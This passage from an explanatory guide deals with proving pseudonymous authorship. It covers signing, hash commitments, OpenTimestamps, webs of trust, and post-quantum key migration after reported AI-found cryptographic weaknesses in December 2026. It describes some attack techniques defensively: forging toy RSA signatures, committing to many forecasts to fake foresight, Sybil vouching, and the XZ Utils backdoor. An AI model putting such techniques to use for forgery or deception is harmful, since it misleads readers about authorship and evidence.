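Gavin Andresen, who had taken over the Bitcoin project from Satoshi, was more careful. He brought a USB stick still in its packaging and expected to check the signature on his own laptop. Wright refused. An assistant went out and bought another laptop, and Andresen recalled that Wright installed the checking software on it. By Mellor's estimate, Andresen had slept three or four hours in the previous 29. The session convinced him, but he later accepted that Wright might have tricked him. Sarah Meiklejohn, one of the experts, testified that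 she could think of hundreds of people who could have compromised the router in minutes, and that the rest of the trick would then have been almost trivial.

In May 2016 Wright published a blog post that his supporters expected to contain a public proof. The signature in it was real, but Wright had copied it from a 2009 Bitcoin transaction that anyone could download, and people noticed within hours. Larch would guard against this trick by putting the date and context in the signed text. The trick fails as soon as a reader checks which text the signature belongs to.

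Wright's supporters then suggested another test. Rory Cellan-Jones, a BBC journalist, sent 0.01701 bitcoin to an address associated with Satoshi so that Wright could send it back, but Wright never did.

Satoshi also had a PGP key, which Wright said he couldn't sign with because unknown people had created it in 2011, after he stopped being Satoshi. But an expert traced the copy on bitcoin.org to 30 October 2008, which was also the date inside the key. Martti Malmi, an early Bitcoin developer, produced a December 2010 email in which Satoshi had sent him the same key. Wright changed his story after seeing Malmi's emails. He also said that the key was only for encryption, although its settings showed that its main purpose was signing. Wright couldn't credibly disown the key because Satoshi had published it early and in more than one place.

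Failing to sign doesn't prove that someone is an impostor, because the real Satoshi could have lost the keys. Wright said he had destroyed them, but his accounts differed. In one he threw a hard drive, and in another he hit a drive with a hammer and stamped on a USB stick. More importantly, he said he did this after the demonstrations and the blog post, so by his own account he still had the keys when people were asking him to use them. The judge, Mellor, inferred that Wright had never had them. He also found that Wright had forged many of his documents, so the case didn't depend on the keys alone. Hogarth Chambers' *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Dr Craig Steven Wright* (2025) reports that Mellor later put Wright under a civil restraint order, initially for three years, and referred the matter to the Attorney General.

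### Checking Larch's retraction

A signature that matched the fingerprint at the foot of the 40 posts would show that whoever wrote them also signed the new statement, unless someone had stolen the key. The new account and the lost password would no longer matter, because the signature would be equally valid on any website. It wouldn't show that the experiments had a bug. It also wouldn't show when Larch signed, because the date in a signature comes from the signer's computer clock, which the signer can set to any date.

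The real Larch could also use the key to deny writing the retraction. A signed statement saying "I did not write the post by Larch_2" would be much more convincing than the same words posted unsigned from a third account.

If the retraction is unsigned, how strongly that suggests forgery depends on how often Larch signs. If Larch has never signed anything, the missing signature is not evidence of forgery. Suppose instead that Larch signed ten of the 40 posts and would leave a genuine retraction unsigned three times out of four, and that the odds are again even that Larch_2 is an impostor. Out of 100 retractions, all 50 forgeries and 37 or 38 of the 50 genuine ones would be unsigned, so a missing signature would raise the probability of forgery only from 50% to 57%.

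If Larch had signed all 40 posts and would fail to sign only one time in 20, the probability would rise to 95%. But Larch_2 claims to have lost a password. If half the people in that position had lost their key as well, the probability would be only 67%. These rates are invented, but they show why Larch should sign routinely and keep a backup of the key somewhere other than the computer that holds the passwords.

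Signing is also a risk for people who need to stay anonymous, because having the private key links them to everything they have signed with it. This happened to the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. *gwern trying to crack DPR's PGP* (2015) describes how his private key appeared in a screenshot among the trial evidence. Gwern, whom people had occasionally accused of being the operator, tried and failed to recover the key. He thought it would be funny to use it to announce, with a valid signature, that he was the operator.

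### When the software misreports what someone signed

The checks above rely on software that can itself go wrong. In December 2025 the security researchers Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter presented 14 flaws in signing and encryption tools at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Brockmeier (2026), in *Responses to gpg.fail*, counts 11 in GnuPG and two in minisign. The other one concerned the OpenPGP format for cleartext signatures. The titles that Solar Designer (2025) copied to a security mailing list fall into these groups:

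- cleartext signatures: 4
- comments attached to minisign signatures: 2
- checks on the keys themselves: 2
- detached signatures: 1
- program output that a reader could confuse with the message: 1
- other problems, with file names, encrypted messages, memory and text decoding: 4

The flaws were in the code that reads messages, and the mathematics of the signatures was sound. In several cases, an attacker without the private key could make a reader believe that the signer had signed a different text. According to a tally by Verbücheln (2025) from the researchers' slides, by the time of the talk the developers had fixed one flaw, mitigated another, and written but not released patches for three more. Seven had no patch, and the developers did not intend to fix the remaining two.

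Werner Koch, who created and maintains GnuPG, was not very alarmed. In his reply, *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (2025), he called a memory error "the only serious bug from their list" and noted that a November release had already fixed it. GnuPG's article says people have known for 30 years how easy cleartext-signed messages are to attack. Walton (2025) pointed the mailing list to a similar warning from 2014. GnuPG still supports cleartext signatures because many systems depend on them.

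Groves (2025) conceded that some of the attacks need a naive user, but argued that software should protect people from their own mistakes. She also thought it irresponsible that the memory fix had not yet reached the older version of GnuPG that most people used. The fix arrived the day after she wrote. The detached-signature flaw affected people who asked GnuPG to write out the text it had verified, and its handbook had recommended a command that did this. Koch, in *T7903* (2025), replied that he had fixed the flaw in early November, and that users should always know which kind of signature they expect.

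Koch's advice would protect a reader who follows the steps above, because with a detached signature the reader already has the signed file and doesn't need GnuPG to produce another. But someone who checks one signature a year is likely to copy a command from an old handbook. The developers of Sequoia, another OpenPGP program, had a similar dispute with the researchers. Sequoia PGP's *Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* (2026) argues that the attack on Sequoia works only if the user ignores the program's output. The developers also admitted that the researchers had found a real bug.

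Brockmeier quotes the security researcher Peter Gutmann, who considers GnuPG "staggeringly complex" and would prefer a program that only checks signatures. This is a good argument for minisign and SSH, although small programs have bugs too. Minisign's two flaws both let attackers insert text into a "trusted comment", a note that the signature is supposed to protect. A reader can avoid that problem by relying only on the signed file.

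### Why few researchers sign

PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, dropped PGP signatures even though programmers have had more practice with signatures than almost anyone. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reports that developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on the major public keyservers, where people would normally look for them, and nearly half of the rest were unusable for other reasons, such as having expired. That left 36% of the keys, or about 385, that could be used for a meaningful check.

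The audit doesn't show that signatures can't work, because Larch's readers would get the key from Larch's own pages and its absence from a keyserver wouldn't matter much. The figures do suggest that few people were checking signatures, since more would presumably have complained about all the keys they couldn't find. The announcement on Python's forum, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, says that basically nobody used the feature. One commenter argued that PyPI was partly to blame, because its administrators had hinted for years that they would remove the feature. Barker thought that PyPI should at least have kept PGP until Sigstore was ready to replace it.

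The software has also long been hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. In 2015 Scott Ruoti and colleagues gave a newer PGP tool to ten pairs of people, and only one pair managed to exchange encrypted email. Signing a file is easier than either task, because the signer doesn't need anyone else's key. But many people formed their opinion of PGP from experiences like these. Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, publishes a fingerprint on his *Contact me* page but calls PGP "awful" and avoids it for most things other than signing code.

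Signing statements is evidently not the norm among alignment researchers, though nobody seems to have counted how many do it. Byrnes's list of accounts doesn't include a key. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gives an email address but no key on his home page. Gwern and Pressman do publish keys. An EA Forum post, *genai and a skeptical hypothesis world*, proposes that everyone have a key pair and sign what they release, because AI fakes will otherwise make people stop trusting what they read.

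Gwern has also used his key against an impersonator. *Blackmail fail* describes how in 2012 someone registered his name on another website and demanded $32 for the accounts, threatening to start using them after a year. Gwern published a signed refusal and copied it to the site's owner and to a mailing list whose members could act as witnesses. He never heard from the extortionist again, though the signature probably had little to do with that. If the extortionist had started posting from the accounts, Gwern's readers would already have had a signed statement to check.

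Most researchers never face an impersonation attack, so for them signing is a regular chore with no visible benefit. Browsers have no button for checking a signature on a forum post, and an author who sees that no readers check has little reason to keep signing. The key can also expire or be lost with an old laptop. Signing helps only after an attack, and by then it may be too late to start.

Jonathan Graves, an academic at the University of British Columbia, publishes a public key in *Verify my Identity* and explains that he does so because of a rise in impersonation accounts. He could wait for impersonation to start because the key is on a university website, which already shows readers whose it is. Larch can't wait that long, having no such page.

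## Dating a claim and keeping signatures valid as algorithms weaken

Signers can give a signature any date they like, so readers need a timestamp, which is evidence that a file existed by a certain date. Timestamps also protect old signatures if someone later finds a way to recover the private key, a risk that became much more realistic in December 2026.

### Committing to a claim without revealing it

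Sometimes an author wants credit for a claim but can't publish it yet. Suppose Larch predicts which of ten AI models will pass a safety test and doesn't want the developers to see the forecast beforehand. Larch can use a hash commitment, which means publishing the hash of the forecast now and the text after the results are out. Anyone can then hash the text and compare the two hashes, which wouldn't match if Larch had changed the forecast.

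A bare hash would give the forecast away, though. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2^10, or 1,024, ways. A laptop can hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matches. Larch therefore has to put a random value in front of the text and publish the hash of the two together:

```
9c41e07ab35d28f6610fd4927be8a35c
Y N N Y Y N Y N N Y
```

The first line has 2^128 possible values, so someone trying a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to get through them all. Larch should announce in advance that the random value is the whole first line and exactly 32 characters long. Otherwise Larch could later claim that the first word of "Not all ten will pass" was part of the random value.

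A commitment could also help with the job applicant who falsely claims to be Larch. Larch could use the usual account to post a hash of a legal name combined with a random value, and years later reveal the name and the value to one employer in confidence. The random value is essential because names are easy to guess. But the employer could pass the proof on.

The main way to cheat is to make many commitments and reveal only one. A cheat writes out all 1,024 possible forecasts, gives each its own random value and publishes the hashes somewhere few people look. When the results come in, the cheat reveals only the forecast that got all ten right. Its hash matches and its date is genuine, even though the cheat knew nothing about the models. Someone making a single random guess had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well. A cheat who settles for nine right answers out of ten needs only about 120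 well-chosen forecasts to guarantee that one of them succeeds.

The cheat can commit to all 1,024 forecasts by publishing a single hash. They hash each forecast, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left. Later, they can show the steps that connect the winning file to that hash. Readers should therefore accept a forecast only if the revealed file hashes directly to the published value.

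The defence is a public numbered list of commitments. Each entry gives the date, the hash, the subject and the day Larch will reveal the text. Readers count any entry that Larch fails to open as a wrong forecast. The cheat would then have 1,024 entries about the same ten models, 1,023 of them wrong. Each entry should also contain the hash of the previous one, so that Larch can't quietly remove or renumber any.

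The list has to be on the account with the 40 posts. Otherwise someone could open 1,024 accounts, post one commitment on each, and abandon all but the one whose forecast proved correct. A new account with a single perfect forecast therefore deserves very little credit, even though its hash matches.

### How timestamping works

A forum's post date is good enough for most purposes, but the forum's administrators or anyone who breaks into the database can change it. A commercial timestamping authority is more independent. The author sends it a hash, and the authority returns a signed note containing the hash and the time. Readers have to trust the authority's honesty and its signing key.

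OpenTimestamps, a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, relies on Bitcoin's public record of transactions instead. It works like this:

1. Larch's software hashes the file, adds a random value and hashes the result again, so the service learns nothing about the file.
2. The software sends this hash to several servers, known as calendars.
3. Each calendar collects hashes from many users and combines them in pairs until one is left.
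4. The calendar puts that last hash into a Bitcoin transaction, which ends up in a block, a batch of transactions that Bitcoin's miners add to the record.
5. Larch's software downloads the hashes that connect the file to the block and saves them in a small proof file.

Larch runs the first two of these commands, with a wait of some hours in between, and a reader runs the third:

```
ots stamp retraction.txt.sig
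ots upgrade retraction.txt.sig.ots
ots verify retraction.txt.sig.ots
```

If eight people had sent hashes, Larch's proof would need three other hashes to reach the final one. With a million people, it would need 20. Once the proof is complete, a reader can check it without the calendars. The full check requires a copy of Bitcoin's records. The OpenTimestamps website offers an easier check, but the reader has to trust the site.

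Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so a forger would have to redo the computing work for an old block and every block since to backdate a file. Block times can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters for an essay.

A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, and Larch might have written the text years earlier. To show that a text is recent, Larch could quote something nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of that morning's latest block. A timestamp also doesn't show who wrote the file, since anyone can timestamp someone else's post. And it doesn't prevent the many-commitments cheat, because stamping 1,024 files is free.

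### The announcements of December 2026

Most small, modern signing keys use elliptic curves. The private key is a very large number, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point on the curve to itself that many times. Computing the public key from the private key takes a fraction of a second, but recovering the private key from the public key should take around 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve, far too many to carry out. Ed25519, a signature scheme that uses such a curve, is common in SSH and GnuPG, and minisign uses it for every key.

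On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three offices judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

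Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so nobody can patch them, but they don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

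NIST (2026), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, also issued a statement, on 3 December. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that this statement named no algorithms either and seemed to concern separate research by Anthropic. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. In the latest news report, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

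### Which algorithms people think are weak

All other public information about which algorithms are affected is inference or hearsay. The inference that has worried people most comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the NSA had told operators to look for unapproved algorithms including Ed25519 and P-256, a 256-bit curve used across much of the internet, but still allowed RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

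Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's May 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the NSA did not call any of the listed algorithms broken.

*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) contains a better clue that P-256 may be weaker than it is rated. NIST estimates that P-256 is about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA and stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. Yet the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems and makes no such exception for P-256. That may be because some old equipment supports nothing better than 2,048-bit RSA. But Google's Chrome will also soon stop trusting P-256 keys in certificates used to verify other certificates, while continuing to trust 2,048-bit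 RSA keys there. That is hard to explain unless someone at Google has reason to think P-256 is the weaker of the two.

According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier edited *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to add word from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call a scheme broken if any attack beats its intended strength, even if the attack is impractical to run. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) accepts the inference but says "No idea" about how badly P-256 is broken.

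P-256 is probably weaker than people thought. Ed25519 may be too, but there is less evidence against it. It uses a different curve, and its presence on the NSA's list means little because the NSA had never approved it. Garrett thinks it is reasonable to suspect Ed25519 if the weakness affects elliptic curves in general, but nobody outside a small circle knows whether it does.

In *A Statement on Replacing Ed25519, and on Quantum-Secure polyproto*, bitfl0wer (2026) announced that polyproto, a communications protocol still in development, will keep Ed25519 until there is proof against it. Waiting does the project no harm because nobody has deployed the protocol yet.

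In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026), Antoine Poinsot and other Bitcoin developers wrote that they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information, but were still making post-quantum signatures their top priority. They aim to draft proposals by the end of January 2027. On 3 December, the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly anyway. Two days later, the companies confirmed that their models had found real weaknesses.

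Unlike polyproto, Larch has a key that readers already rely on. Making a second key takes a few minutes, so Larch can make one without first deciding who is right about Ed25519.

### HAWK and the risk in newer schemes

Post-quantum schemes can also turn out to be weak. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on it. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

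HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover a private key, an attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice are related. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make this easier, but not whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. The model found one, which cut the expected work for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

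Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on other schemes. ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that the NSA recommends, also uses lattices, but Anthropic found no effect on it. On 30 November Anthropic published separate, theoretical work on the type of lattice behind the new standards. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", although the results have no practical consequences today. According to the joint statement, the secret findings are unrelated to this work.

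The sensible response is a hybrid signature, which combines an old scheme with a new one. It is valid only if both parts verify, so a forger has to break both. If Ed25519 is broken, a hybrid of Ed25519 and ML-DSA is still as strong as ML-DSA alone.

### What happens to old signatures

The toy RSA key again has public numbers 33 and 3 and private key 7. A forger who has recovered the 7 can sign a new text whose hash is 5. Raising 5 to the power of 7 gives 78,125, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 14, which is the signature. A reader who checks it raises 14 to the power of 3, divides the result, 2,744, by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash, so the check passes. Larch's own signature on the same text would also have been 14, so even an expert could not tell the forgery from a genuine signature.

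The forger could put any date in the text, including one from before the break. Larch could also disown an embarrassing old post by claiming that a forger wrote it.

A timestamp can date a signature and keep it valid after its algorithm is broken, if the timestamp was made before the break. Suppose OpenTimestamps shows that a signature file existed in March 2024. If nobody could recover Ed25519 keys then, whoever made the signature had Larch's key, even if Ed25519 is later broken. The timestamp has to cover the signature, because a timestamp on the text alone shows only that somebody had written those words by 2024, and the signature could have been forged later.

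It isn't clear when "early enough" ended. Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they made their discoveries in "recent months" and are keeping the exact timing secret. Soghoian raises the possibility, without evidence, that the NSA knew of the weaknesses earlier. A timestamp from 2024 is therefore stronger evidence than one from December 2026, which will be much stronger than one from 2030.

There is no sign that anyone can forge Larch's signature today. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" might mean a barely practical attack that few organisations could afford. Those few would have more lucrative targets than a forum post. *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* (rueda, 2026) quotes Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, who took comfort that cryptocurrencies would have it 10,000 times worse. But Larch can't withdraw a public key that people have already copied,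 and a cheap attack ten years from now would still work on it.

The timestamp itself must not depend on the broken algorithm. If a timestamping authority signs its timestamps with P-256, a forger who can break P-256 can forge them too. OpenTimestamps avoids this because its proofs rely on hashes. Someone who could forge Bitcoin signatures could steal coins but still couldn't add a file to an old block. Hash functions have held up better so far. In its July work, Anthropic reported less than tenfold improvements in attacks on two of them. Neither was SHA-256, the one OpenTimestamps uses.

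### Moving to a new key

Larch should first find out which keys are affected. OpenNET's *Выявление и замена ключей SSH и PGP*, a Russian guide from 5 December, does this by searching the output of two commands:

```
ssh-add -L
gpg -k --keyid-format long
```

The relevant entries contain "25519" or "nistp256". The first command shows only the SSH keys currently loaded, so Larch should also check the key files on disk and on backup drives. Any minisign key belongs on the list too.

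The next step is to make a new key, and here the tools are uneven:

- **OpenSSH:** The hybrid of ML-DSA-44 and Ed25519 was an optional feature in version 10.4. The developers enabled it in version 10.6, in October 2026, and Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing*, warns that keys from the experimental versions won't do. Many computers don't have 10.6 yet. McDaniel, in *A Quick Guide to Upgrading Your GitHub SSH Keys for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists Ubuntu 26.10 at version 10.5 and Microsoft's preview at 10.4.
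- **GnuPG:** OpenNET suggests a P-384 key, which is only a stopgap.
- **GitHub:** The site has protected its connections with post-quantum cryptography since October, but that doesn't change how users sign. McDaniel found that its documentation still lists only RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 keys. Larch could use a P-384 key, which is a type of ECDSA key, for signed commits and a hybrid key for statements.

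With OpenSSH 10.6, Larch would run:

```
ssh-keygen -t ssh-mldsa44-ed25519 -C larch -f larch_key_2026
```

Without `-C larch`, the program normally labels the public key with the user's login name and the computer's name, either of which could reveal who Larch is. Someone who has to use an older version can make a P-384 key with `ssh-keygen -t ecdsa -b 384`. According to rueda, OpenSSH's developers made P-384 the default for new keys in the development version on 3 December. The next day they added a stronger hybrid of ML-DSA-87 and P-384, but they haven't enabled it by default.

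Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. The last column of the table gives the number of characters each signature would take up if Larch pasted it into a post as ordinary encoded text, without headers.

| Scheme | Signature in bytes | Characters as text |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 88 |
| ECDSA with P-384 | 96 | 128 |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 | 512 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 3,228 |
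| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | 10,476 |
| SLH-DSA, fast version at the same strength | 17,088 | 22,784 |

SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions for its security, so it would survive a failure of both elliptic curves and lattices. Its large signatures are a serious drawback for websites that send them with every connection, but signatures for all 40 of Larch's posts would total about 314 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. The obstacle for Larch is software, because few readers would know how to check a post with OpenSSL, a general cryptography toolkit that has supported SLH-DSA since 2025.

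As with any change of key, Larch then signs a short statement with the old key, giving the date and both keys' fingerprints. Signing it again with the new key shows that Larch holds that key too. Larch must do this before anyone publishes an attack, because after that a forger could announce a rival key in the same way.

Larch should also use the old key to sign a list of the hashes of all 40 posts, which covers any that Larch never signed individually. Finally, Larch should timestamp the list, the statement, the public keys and every signature file, and store the proofs in several places. Separate timestamps are best, because they let a reader check one file without downloading the rest.

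Readers should still keep the old public key for checking old posts, but they need to stop accepting new signatures from it. SSH has a way to do this. In the `allowed_signers` file, the reader adds an expiry date to the line with Larch's old key:

```
larch valid-before="20261231" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...
```

The verification command in Arch Linux's *ssh-keygen* manual has an option, `-O verify-time=`, that sets the date used to judge the signature. The reader should enter the date from the OpenTimestamps proof, never one from the text. A signature with a proof from March 2024 would pass, but one that a forger made in 2030 would fail even if the forger had backdated the text.

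## Linking a key to a person through vouching

If Larch loses both the password and the key, no signature can connect a new account with the 40 old posts. But two forum members who have corresponded with Larch for years could question the new account's owner and tell everyone else what they concluded. PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, built this kind of vouching into the program in the early 1990s by letting people sign one another's keys. These signatures form a network called a web of trust, in which a chain of people who vouch for one another's keys can link two strangers.

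### What a signature on a key asserts

Someone vouches for a public key by signing it together with the name attached to it. The signer is asserting only that the key belongs to whoever goes by that name, not that the key's owner is honest or checks carefully before signing other people's keys.

GnuPG lets signers record how carefully they checked a key, on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 1 means the signer believes the key belongs to the person who claims it but didn't verify this, and the manual suggests using it to vouch for a pseudonymous user. By default, GnuPG ignores level 1 signatures when it works out which keys to accept, but it counts level 0 signatures, where the signer says nothing about how they checked. If a member vouched for Larch's key and honestly chose level 1, most readers' software would therefore ignore the signature, although it would count a careless one left at level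 0.

Suppose a reader has checked Alice's key in person. Alice has signed Bob's key, and Bob has signed Larch's. The reader can accept Bob's key if she trusts Alice to check keys before signing them. To accept Larch's key, she also has to trust Bob, whom she has never met, to do the same. In GnuPG, the reader sets her trust in each person separately. By default, GnuPG accepts a key signed by one person she trusts fully or three she trusts partly, and it follows chains of at most five steps.

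Each signature in a chain adds a chance of error. If signers are right 95% of the time, all five signatures in a chain are correct only 77% of the time. Adding a second chain of five different signers raises the chance that at least one chain is fully correct to about 95%. These figures assume that signers make mistakes independently, which they often don't, since ten people at a key-signing party may all have looked at the same fake passport.

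### How the Linux kernel does it

The Linux kernel has the best-documented web of trust still in use. Its developers began building it after the 2011 break-in at kernel.org and immediately disagreed about what a signer should check. In the mailing-list thread *kernel.org status* (2011), Adrian Bunk wanted a clear public policy like that of Debian, another large free-software project. H. Peter Anvin's test was whether the signer would swear to the person's identity in court. One participant replied that any American high school student knows how easy it is to get a fake ID, and suggested relying instead on personal knowledge of how someone talks.

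Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the project, didn't expect much from signatures. Brown, in *Zack’s Kernel News*, quotes him as writing after the break-in that "*real* trust comes from people, not from signatures". He had checked a few signatures, but he was reassured most by reading the commits and emails and seeing that people were acting as he expected. That was a reasonable test in 2011, but it is much weaker evidence now that a model can produce emails in the expected manner. Torvalds has also relied on keys himself. In another column, Brown describes Torvalds refusing security patches from Kees Cook, a well-known developer, because the key was not the one Cook normally used, even though Torvalds thought the patches themselves looked fine.

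A developer who wants a kernel.org account needs signatures from at least two people who already have one. According to *Getting a kernel.org account*, a signer is stating that they have worked with the developer and vouch for their identity; the aim is not to verify government documents. The project also doesn't require a legal name in a patch's sign-off line, as Blake (2026) acknowledged in *Documentation* after another developer pointed it out.

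Developers usually sign keys at conferences, but they can also do it by video call:

1. The applicant emails the public key to the signers before the call.
2. On the call, the signers satisfy themselves that this is the person they know, by appearance or by talking about work they have done together.
3. The applicant reads the key's fingerprint aloud, and each signer compares it with the key they received.
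4. After the call, each signer signs the key and emails it back.

Signers must have met the applicant before or worked with them for some time. They are instructed to insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes. The suggested topics for the call, such as patches and past discussions, are a weak point because most kernel discussion takes place on public mailing lists, and an impostor could have a model read all of it beforehand. A question about a private conversation, such as one over dinner, would be a better test.

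The project also keeps a public collection of keys, the keyring, which had 602 valid keys in 2025. A new key needs one signature from someone already in the keyring, and every key must link to Torvalds's through a chain of at most five steps.

Few people follow those chains themselves. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* tells users to give Torvalds's key full trust, which makes GnuPG accept the keys he signed directly but none further along the chain. For the other keys, users download the keyring, and a script checks that its latest change was signed with a key that either the user or Torvalds has signed. In practice, users rely on the keyring's maintainers, chiefly Ryabitsev.

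The keys need constant upkeep. The administrators add updated keys by hand and email account holders 30, 10 and 3 days before a key expires. The change log in *Kernel developers PGP keys* shows that Ryabitsev added three developers' keys within a few days, while Uwe Kleine-König was removing signatures that used SHA-1, an obsolete hash function.

Replacing a key is harder than renewing one, because a new key starts with no signatures. Sakkinen, a kernel maintainer who wanted a key of a different length, asked whether he could transfer the trust in his old key to the new one or had to meet other maintainers in person again. Ryabitsev advises developers that a paper backup matters more as they collect more signatures. Many developers could soon face Sakkinen's problem at once if Ed25519, the algorithm used in kernel.org's own examples, is broken. An attacker who then recovered one developer's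 main key could vouch for anybody.

### Flooded keys and visible friendships

For many years people exchanged keys and signatures through a network of public keyservers. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the servers never deleted anything. In June 2019 somebody exploited this by attaching around 150,000 junk signatures to the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. GnuPG could freeze when it tried to import such a key.

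The developers' fix disabled much of the web of trust. GnuPG began ignoring other people's signatures on keys it fetched from keyservers, and a new server, keys.openpgp.org, omitted those signatures. In *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git*, Ryabitsev (2019) announced that the kernel project would distribute its developers' keys through Git instead of keyservers. He noted that European privacy law had already led many operators to shut their keyservers down, and that people now saw the web of trust as obsolete because it couldn't scale to the whole internet. Ryabitsev (2022) later removed the advice on keyservers from the kernel's documentation, calling them "largely a thing of the past".

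A curated list stopped the flooding because strangers can't write to it, but the loss of privacy remained. Strangers can use signatures only if they can see them, so anyone can look up who has vouched for whom, and the kernel's repository even includes diagrams of the chains. Each signature also has a date. If five of the 60 participants in a workshop signed Larch's key that weekend, Larch was probably one of the other 55.

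### Two years of good work

In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Other accounts with almost no history, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan was a maintainer by early 2023, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attackers into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a month later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long.

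LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* says Jia Tan took two years to become a maintainer of XZ Utils, while Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* describes nearly three years of building a reputation. Affinidi, which sells identity software, presents the attack as proof that key signing has limits. The attack didn't test key signing directly, because XZ Utils had no rule like the kernel's. Nobody is known to have met Jia Tan, and a required webcam call would at least have inconvenienced the attackers.

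It might not have stopped them, though. A state could easily supply someone to sit in front of the camera. More importantly, Collin had worked with Jia Tan for two years and could honestly have signed Jia Tan's key under the kernel's definition, since the key did belong to the person who had written the patches. The backdoored releases carried valid signatures from Jia Tan, and there was never any doubt that they came from the same contributor.

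Vouching for someone's identity therefore doesn't establish their intentions, however thorough the check. LWN's *Security quote of the week* makes a similar point about Google's checks on app developers. Knowing a developer's legal name doesn't show whether an app is harmful, but users of F-Droid, a store for free software, can inspect an app's source code. The equivalent for Larch would be to publish the experiments' code and data. Someone could write 39 sound posts to be believed on the fortieth, but readers who could rerun its experiment wouldn't have to guess at the motive.

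### How a limit on vouches contains fakes

Vouching can do more against a Sybil attack, where the number of false identities matters more than what any one of them intends.

Giving every member five vouches fails because each fake member gets five too. If an attacker fools three members into vouching only for fakes, they can admit 15. Those 15 can admit 75 more, who can admit another 375, and so on.

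Advogato, a site for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in 1999, avoided this by limiting how much trust members could pass on. A few founders started with a fixed supply of units. Each accepted member used up one unit and could pass on only what was left of the units they received. If the three fooled members each have five units to pass on, at most 15 fakes get in. The attacker can create a million fakes that all vouch for one another, but every unit that reaches them still has to come through those three members.

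Members near the founders can pass on more units than distant ones, so an attacker who fools one founder might get a hundred fake accounts admitted. The fake accounts can also use up units that would otherwise have reached real newcomers. The limit does not help against an impostor like Larch_2, who needs only one account.

SybilLimit, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2008, uses a network of existing relationships and needs no founders. Each user's software sends out many random walks along those relationships and records the last link each walk crosses. A user accepts a stranger if one of the stranger's last links matches one of the user's own, and a further rule limits how many strangers any one link can admit. If few real people are connected to fakes, walks that start among real people rarely reach the fakes, so matches with fakes are also rare.

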